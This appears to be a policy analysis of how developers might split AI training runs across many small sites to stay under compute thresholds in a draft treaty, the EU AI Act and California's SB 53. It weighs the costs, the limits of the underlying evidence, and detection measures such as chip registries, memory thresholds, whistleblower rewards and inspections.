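Rahman concludes from these results that a developer could evade the draft treaty with $1.6 million of hardware, the EU AI Act with $31 million and California's SB 53 with $3.8 billion. These figures include chips, servers and networking equipment, but not buildings, electricity or staff.

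His targets are in local-equivalent compute, but the laws count every operation. Counted that way, the 101-site run comes close to California's threshold, and a run a quarter larger would pass it for somewhat over $110 million, much less than $3.8 billion. However, the model would be poor for its cost, with quality-adjusted compute below 10^25.

Going from 34 sites to 4,706 multiplies the cost by more than 120 but the quality-adjusted compute by only about three. In the largest run, each pair of sites splits a 180-billion-parameter model that is too large for one site. The sites must then exchange activations over slow links, and Rahman's figures imply that the chips spend nearly all their time waiting. They train at less than 3 percent of their peak speed, compared with 40 percent in the smaller runs.

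The largest run also processes far more text than anyone has used. Training operations are estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, so 2.5 × 10^26 operations on a 180-billion-parameter model would process about 235 trillion tokens. A single cluster with 10^26 operations would do best with a model of about 800 billion parameters and 21 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1-405B was trained on 15.6 trillion.

Rahman acknowledges that he assumes developers have enough good text for these runs without repeating any. He writes that the largest runs imply "tens of trillions of unique tokens", more than developers have collected from the open web. His own compute figures imply about ten times that many, so a developer with 15 trillion tokens would have to train on each about 15 times. Rahman expects this repetition to have a moderate effect on quality, but his formula for χ does not include it. The 34-site run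 needs about 29 trillion tokens, so the shortage of text is milder there, and it is absent at the scale of the treaty's ban.

### Whether such a model would be at the frontier

Rahman's conclusion calls the possible models "as capable as current frontier models", but his numbers don't support this for the most recent ones. The $3.8 billion run has a quality-adjusted compute of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 24 times below the estimate of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, a 2025 model. The gap is smaller for GPT-5, for which Rahman cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10^25. The simulated run designed to match GPT-5 reaches only 1.9 × 10^25 after the discount for overtraining, 3.5 times below that estimate.

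Rahman replies that the discount is too harsh because developers overtrain their models on purpose. A smaller model takes less compute each time someone uses it, and the compute used to run a model over its lifetime is usually within a factor of ten of the compute used to train it. This is a good defense of mild overtraining, such as that of Llama 3.1-405B, which was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, 1.5 times the best ratio by Rahman's figures. But his largest run exceeds the best ratio 51-fold, and the discount is probably more accurate there.

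Better training methods could also make up for missing compute. If their efficiency kept improving 3-fold a year, as Rahman assumes for today's conditions, then in about three years 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough to match Grok 4's training. At the 50 percent a year he assumes under a treaty, that would take nearly eight years. This delay offers some reassurance to a government that wants to stay ahead of secret developers, but not to one that fears a particular capability, because a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model every year.

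Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that limits on training work only if dangerous models need large monitored clusters and the models developers can train below the limit remain harmless. He regards distributed training as one of the main ways the first condition could fail, although a developer would still need a lot of total compute. Improvements in training methods threaten the second condition, even without distributed training.

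### Extrapolation beyond the experiments

Rahman fitted the efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 learners. His conclusions extrapolate them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many learners. The two-site run requires extrapolating only in model size, and experiments with two learners have consistently shown little or no loss. The 34-site run has about twice as many learners as any experiment behind the formula. The formula is close to a guess for runs with hundreds or thousands of sites.

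Rahman says he generally chose pessimistic values for the untested range, and they are lower than those implied by Epoch AI's extrapolation. For 34 learners, Epoch AI's rule gives an efficiency of 50 percent, while Rahman uses 37 percent. For 625 learners, the figures are 28 and 15 percent. But both draw on the Google measurements by Charles and colleagues, which stopped at eight learners, so their rough agreement provides little independent evidence.

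Covenant-72B was a better test of Rahman's simulator because Lidin and colleagues published it after he had first built the simulator. The participants' chips were busy almost all the time, as the simulator predicted for a run not limited by communication. The updates tolerated about nine times the 16-fold compression that Rahman had assumed, and he raised his default to 150-fold. The model was similar in quality to Llama 2 70B despite training on less text, which he takes as support for his predictions at this size.

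This is good evidence about communication. It is much weaker evidence about the loss from averaging many learners, which dominates Rahman's results, because the run had at most 20 learners and no conventionally trained model for comparison. Each participant also had at least 18 H100-equivalents by the speeds Rahman lists, slightly more than his rules allow.

The effect of dividing the model between sites is even less certain. For a model split into eight parts, Rahman's cautious setting for activation compression gives an η_act of about 0.56, which would cut the quality-adjusted compute of a 2,000-site run by 49 percent relative to his best guess. The cautious setting deserves some weight because Janson and colleagues could not reproduce the lossless compression that Pluralis claimed.

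DeepMind fitted the scaling law behind χ to models with up to 280 billion parameters and 6 × 10^23 FLOP of training, and Rahman notes that beyond this range the discount could be too large or too small. He also assumes that every site finishes its share of the work on time, though methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo make this assumption less important. He considers the finding that a developer could cross the thresholds robust, but not the exact values above 10^26 FLOP. The evidence seems to justify confidence in the estimates for up to a few dozen sites, and much less in the rows with hundreds or thousands.

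### Who would want to train this way

A company that can use a normal data center has little reason to train across small sites. Rahman estimates that 10^25 FLOP at 100 Mbit/s would cost about three times as much as in a single cluster. The cost ratio is much higher for larger runs. At his prices, about 2,000 H100s in one place could perform 10^26 FLOP in 740 days for roughly $100 million, compared with $3.8 billion for the small sites. Only about 400 H100s, or $21 million, would be needed to match the quality of the model that the small sites would actually produce.

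Epoch AI expects frontier companies to avoid training over the internet because they can afford to build more efficient data centers. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to keep their lead, partly because they can quickly adopt any improvement small projects discover.

Existing laws don't change this calculation much. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million, so a developer determined to break it would save a great deal of money by training in an ordinary data center and not reporting the model. The European duties are heavier, but they consist of tests and documentation for a model that the developer may legally train.

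A ban would be different because the developer could no longer train in an ordinary data center at any price. Rahman calls the extra cost "economically unpalatable" at present but thinks developers might pay it if regulation blocked them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers calls the costs unappealing but not prohibitive. This is plausible for the richest companies. Epoch AI's cost model estimates that a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so $3.8 billion is about a tenth of what Colossus 2 would cost.

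Publicly available models make such a run less attractive. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1-405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Even Rahman's most expensive run is equivalent to less compute than that. Many organizations could afford $1.6 million for two sites, the scale at which the treaty's ban begins, but the weights of DeepSeek-V3, which used two to three times the compute, are already public. A secret developer would need another reason to start from scratch, such as training data that nobody else has or a much better method. Such a method would also be the strongest reason for a government to worry.

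Most people who train on scattered hardware today want publicity. Kryś and colleagues describe their goal as collectively owned models that can rival those of large companies, and estimate that startups in this field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025. These groups publish their methods and usually their models. Epoch AI still sees them as a practical constraint on regulation. If open projects can train models up to a certain size on scattered machines, rules that rely on large data centers can't control models below that size, whether or not anyone is hiding their training.

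*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. It cites Mueller's argument that governing AI compute as a general capability would require total control of distributed computing. Rahman's results suggest a slower and more uneven loss of control. Small sites already seem able to exceed the lowest proposed limits, but each further increase in quality requires far more resources than the last, and the most capable models still need large sites.

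A secret is also harder to keep with more sites, because somebody has to install and repair the machines at each one. MIRI argues that an evader with "tens of thousands of nodes" could not be sure of every technician's silence. Rahman's largest run has fewer than 5,000 sites. The argument still holds at that size, but it is much weaker for the 34 sites that reach 10^25 FLOP, and two or three trusted people could maintain the two sites that exceed the treaty's ban threshold.

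## Proposed ways to keep split runs detectable

A regulator may not notice 34 small sites, but their owner still has to buy the chips, pay for them and recruit staff to run them. Most proposals for catching split runs track these activities instead of looking for the buildings. Rahman rated how well six measures would work, if governments adopted them, against private developers and against states that run or protect a secret project.

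| Measure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold of 1,280 GB | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
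| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

The ratings are Rahman's judgment. He supports them with written arguments, and with his simulator for the memory and bandwidth measures, but he doesn't calculate any probability of detection. He also recommends tracking purchases and payments but doesn't rate that measure. He rates no measure above medium against a state, and he expects none of them to defeat a determined state alone.

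### How scattering adds to the evidence

In Rahman's simulation, small sites need about 75,000 H100s to perform 10^26 FLOP in two years, nearly 40 times as many as a single cluster. Those chips have to be ordered, then delivered, installed and repaired at 4,706 sites. The difference is smaller at 10^25 FLOP, but a run still needs 544 chips across 34 sites.

Training faster doesn't remove an evader's risk of discovery. Rahman expects some evaders to prefer short runs because that risk builds up over time. But finishing in six months instead of two years takes at least four times as many sites, so the total number of site-days on which someone might notice the run doesn't fall.

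Small runs leave far less evidence. The $1.6 million of hardware that can exceed the draft treaty's ban threshold is an ordinary purchase for a university or a medium-sized company.

### Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and when the owner sells or retires it. Rahman traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by Fist and Grunewald for enforcing export controls. Because a registry would count all of an owner's chips wherever they are, it could reveal many small sites as well as large campuses. To detect a run split among cloud providers, the regulator would also need the providers' rental records, since the providers own those chips.

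Location checks would show whether a registered chip is where its owner claims. In a method that Brass and Aarne proposed in 2024, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it look nearer. A chip that should be in Malaysia but has moved to China would fail a check from a server in Kuala Lumpur.

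Rahman argues that if most AI chips answered such checks, a regulator could find the sites of a split run directly, and a large group of chips that stopped answering would be a warning. But the checks may not be accurate enough to find the sites. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell most countries apart, but not to identify a building or show whether 32 chips in one city form one site or two.

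The closest existing tool is Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia program that owners install on their servers. It sends data about the chips to a service Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it works with the H100's generation and the next two, but can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on the newer two. The A100, which Rahman finds is often the best choice for an evader, is older than all three generations.

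On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the program at specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States, but it gave no start date. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the program covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia disclosed no penalties for noncompliance. The program reaches roughly 1 percent of the world's chips, by Epoch AI's count. Companies that host their own hardware don't have to use it.

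The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would set tracking rules for exported chips. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called these rules untested and possibly infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that tracking is feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

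The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or checking the inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version that gives the department up to a year to do so and lets it choose among several methods. Rehman has no legal training, but the quoted text is clear on both points. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense package, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland). Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century.

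Even if the bill passes, it would do little about split runs. It is meant to keep chips out of China, and the March version covers chips exported or transferred abroad. An American company with 34 small sites in the United States would have nothing to report.

More ambitious proposals would build the limit into the chip. Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless a government renews its license. A meter on the chip could count its operations against an allowance, and a regulator could add up the allowances to find the most compute a developer could use across all its sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks per chip, which would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. But it estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and wide deployment another four years. If work began in 2026, the design would not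 cover enough chips before late 2031.

A related mechanism would allow fast communication only within an approved group of chips. Rahman writes that this would directly block the traffic DiLoCo depends on. That seems doubtful, because DiLoCo lets sites train together over slow links, which the mechanism would still allow.

### A memory threshold beside the compute threshold

Rahman points out that every cluster threshold proposed or enacted so far counts only computing speed. Some older chips are slow but have a lot of memory, so a site can stay below such a threshold and still hold a large model. Fifty A100s are about as fast as 16 H100s and have three times the memory. He therefore proposes that the draft treaty also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

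The table uses his figures to show the largest site that could avoid registration with and without the memory rule.

| Chip | Chips allowed by the compute limit alone | Chips allowed by both limits | Speed under both limits (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100, 80 GB | 50 | 16 | 5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 26 | 10 | 6 |
| Nvidia GH200 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The largest model that fits at one site falls from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. A developer who wants a better model must either overtrain the small one or split a larger one between sites. Rahman estimates that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would then cost about 50 percent more, and that matching the original quality would take about five times as many sites. The cost would probably rise less than fivefold because many of the sites would be smaller. At his prices, 16 A100s cost about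 $230,000 with servers and networking, compared with about $900,000 for 16 GH200s.

The memory threshold has no effect on sites that use H100s, because 16 of them have exactly 1,280 GB. Rahman's cheapest configurations for both 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP use such sites, so the threshold would not make either more expensive. It helps mainly between these scales, where the simulated evaders choose GH200s or A100s. It also does not affect runs on company campuses or at cloud providers, whose clusters are already far above the compute limit.

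Rahman expects little burden on other users, since research workstations and servers with eight H100s would stay well below the limit. But a single server with eight B200s has 1,536 GB of memory and about 18 H100-equivalents of compute, so it would exceed both limits. No government has adopted the memory threshold. Enforcing it would require a chip registry or inspections, because a developer willing to ignore other registration rules could ignore this one too.

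### Rewards for whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can reveal any kind of split run, including one spread over several cloud providers, because they may know what the machines are for. If n people know about a run, and each independently has a chance p of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 2 percent with two people, 29 percent with 34 and 82 percent with 170. A memory threshold that forced a developer to use 170 sites instead of 34 would make a report much more likely, if each site had its own technician. But real staff would not decide independently, and one technician could look after several sites. Many might also believe that they were maintaining ordinary servers.

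Rahman models a reward scheme on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would do the same for violations of chip export rules. It would require the Commerce Department to open a secure reporting platform within 120 days and to start investigating credible reports within 60 days, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The act would bar employers from dismissing or harassing people for lawful reports.

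The Senate passed the bill without objection on May 20, 2026, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*. A House committee approved its own version, but whistleblower.law last listed the bill as pending in the House. Eastland's list of three chip bills for the defense package does not include it.

The bill rewards reports of smuggled chips, not of unauthorized training. Rahman wants a parallel program for training runs, but rewards set as a percentage of fines work only if the fines are large. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026) notes that the chip bill pays rewards only when an enforcement action exceeds $1 million. California's SB 53 caps its penalties at $1 million, so the same program attached to that law would pay nothing for a single maximum fine.

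Rewards would help least against a state. An engineer on a secret government project abroad can't easily collect an American reward or rely on American courts for protection, so Rahman rates the measure low in that case.

### Purchases and payments

Investigators can also look for a split run in customs records, invoices and bank transfers. This works best for owned hardware, whether it sits on a campus or at many small sites. These records could also link accounts at several cloud providers if one company paid for all of them. Rahman thinks purchases on the scale of his $441 million run are easy to detect when a private company in a market economy makes them.

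The evidence on chip smuggling is mixed. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the nonprofit C4ADS examined trade from 2022 to 2025 and found purchases by shell companies and shipments through several Southeast Asian countries. C4ADS linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to one Singapore company, Megaspeed. US and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year over suspected diversion, which the company denies.

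The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who sponsored the whistleblower bill, says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. So investigators can find large secret flows of chips, but sometimes only after a lot of hardware has moved. The hardware in Rahman's 10^25 FLOP run costs $31 million, less than a third of the smallest network's transactions. A search of purchase records would be more likely to catch such a run if the regulator already had a suspect.

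Governments already use these methods against smugglers. Applying them to legal chips would require a register of buyers or a legal duty to explain large purchases, because buying 544 chips through several firms is not illegal in itself.

### Short-notice inspections

An inspector who arrives with little warning can count the chips at a site, see how they are connected and question the staff. Rahman notes that under nuclear treaties, the United States and Russia each made 18 such visits a year to the other's nuclear sites between 2011 and 2022. At that rate, an inspectorate could visit all 34 sites of the 10^25 FLOP run during the two years the run takes, if it knew where they were. Visiting the 4,706 sites of the largest run would take more than 250 years.

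Inspections therefore work as a second step, after a registry, a purchase record or an informant has produced a list of addresses. They can confirm any kind of split run, including one on rented chips if the law gives inspectors access to the provider's buildings. Finding one site can also lead investigators to the others.

If inspectors visit sites one at a time, a run that tolerates lost sites can continue without the one under inspection. Closing one of 34 equal sites would barely slow the run, and it would alert the developer to the investigation. Rahman recommends inspecting the suspected sites at the same time, which is harder because inspectors must find most of the network before they visit any of it.

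The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes short-notice inspections, but no country has agreed to it. The March version of the Chip Security Act, as quoted by Rehman, has a weaker provision that lists "periodic on-site audits" as one method Commerce could choose. Rehman objects that an owner who expects a visit can move the evidence first. Nvidia has also promised checks at customers' sites after delivery. These would show whether the chips had left the site, but not whether they were training part of a larger model.

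### Limits on bandwidth and traffic monitoring

Slower connections would make split runs much more expensive. The table gives Rahman's cheapest configurations for 10^25 FLOP at different speeds.

| Connection speed | Sites | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 3,082 | $2.8 billion |
| 30 Mbit/s | 168 | $119 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | 34 | $31 million |
| 1 Gbit/s | 16 | $13 million |

A bandwidth cap would have to be near 10 Mbit/s to make a split run cost billions. The average American connection downloads at 310 Mbit/s and uploads at 57, so a cap that low would severely disrupt ordinary internet use. Capping only suspicious customers would require the regulator to know who they were. This explains why Rahman rejects the measure despite rating it as highly effective against private developers.

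Monitoring traffic is less intrusive but, in his view, almost useless. A site in his 10^25 FLOP run needs less than 40 Mbit/s, which an average American connection can carry. He may understate how unusual this traffic would look. A constant 40 Mbit/s is about 13 TB a month, and few households use that much, though many businesses do.

### Whether compute thresholds remain workable

Dean Ball's autumn 2024 essay in Hyperdimensional gives other reasons besides splitting to doubt compute thresholds. Compute gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies. Raising the threshold creates another problem, because developers also learn to do more with the same compute. He notes that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks after 18 months. A model can also perform better by using more compute on each answer, which training thresholds don't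 count.

Later evidence supports much of this. At the rate of improvement Rahman uses, 37 percent more compute per dollar each year, the $100 million cluster that can perform 10^26 FLOP in two years would cost about $21 million five years later. But these problems apply equally to models trained in one building and models trained across forty.

Ball wondered whether a run could span data centers with different owners and whether it could mix types of chips. Covenant-72B has since shown that the first is possible, and Decoupled DiLoCo has shown the second for two generations of Google's chips. But Covenant-72B used only about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP, and Rahman's costs rise steeply above that scale. Splitting is therefore a serious problem for low thresholds and for checks on individual customers, but so far a much smaller one for a 10^26 FLOP rule on models.

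Ball describes how later drafts of SB 1047 kept the threshold from spreading to small firms. They covered a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million, so the effective compute limit rises as prices fall. Splitting a run would not help a developer stay under the cost limit, because a split run costs more than a single-cluster run that produces a model of the same quality.

In *It's just distributed computing*, Mueller goes further and questions whether AI is something separate that a government can regulate. He argues that the term covers many applications of machine learning, all running on a worldwide system of networked computers, and that primitive forms date back to the 1950s. If he is right, a rule on AI compute would regulate computing in general.

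This fits small runs well but large runs badly. Pluralis-8B, which trained mostly on consumer graphics cards, exceeded the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty requires approval and monitoring, so a government that wanted to supervise every such run would have to monitor home computers. For larger runs, even Folding@home at its peak speed would have needed more than a year to perform 10^26 FLOP. Runs of that size still need large numbers of specialized chips, which a government can count more easily than home computers.

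Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training changes where the chips can be but not how many a developer needs, so they expect controls on chip exports to remain useful. The losses from splitting a run support this view. Kryś and colleagues also suggest that export rules take account of memory speed and the networking equipment inside servers, since each learner in a split run still needs fast memory and networking.

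Smugglers have already moved more hardware past export controls than a 10^25 FLOP run would need. Renting chips abroad is another way around the controls, which the Commerce Department addressed with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the rule requires licenses for certain shipments to foreign data centers that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. If officials judge each data center separately, a customer could still spread its rentals among several.

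A March 2025 article in Transformer argues that split runs would be detectable because few companies own enough chips to train a frontier model. A government could track those companies' purchases however many buildings they used. The article adds that even small secret sites would need huge amounts of new fiber between them, which builders could not hide. Later research has weakened this second argument, because sites can use existing internet connections if they merge their updates infrequently.

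The argument from ownership is still strong at the frontier. The five largest owners hold 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and few others could assemble enough of the remaining 29 percent, about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, to match the leading models without drawing attention. But that remainder is more than enough for someone who only wants to cross a fixed threshold. Rahman's 10^26 FLOP run would use less than 2 percent of it, and his 10^25 FLOP run about 0.01 percent.
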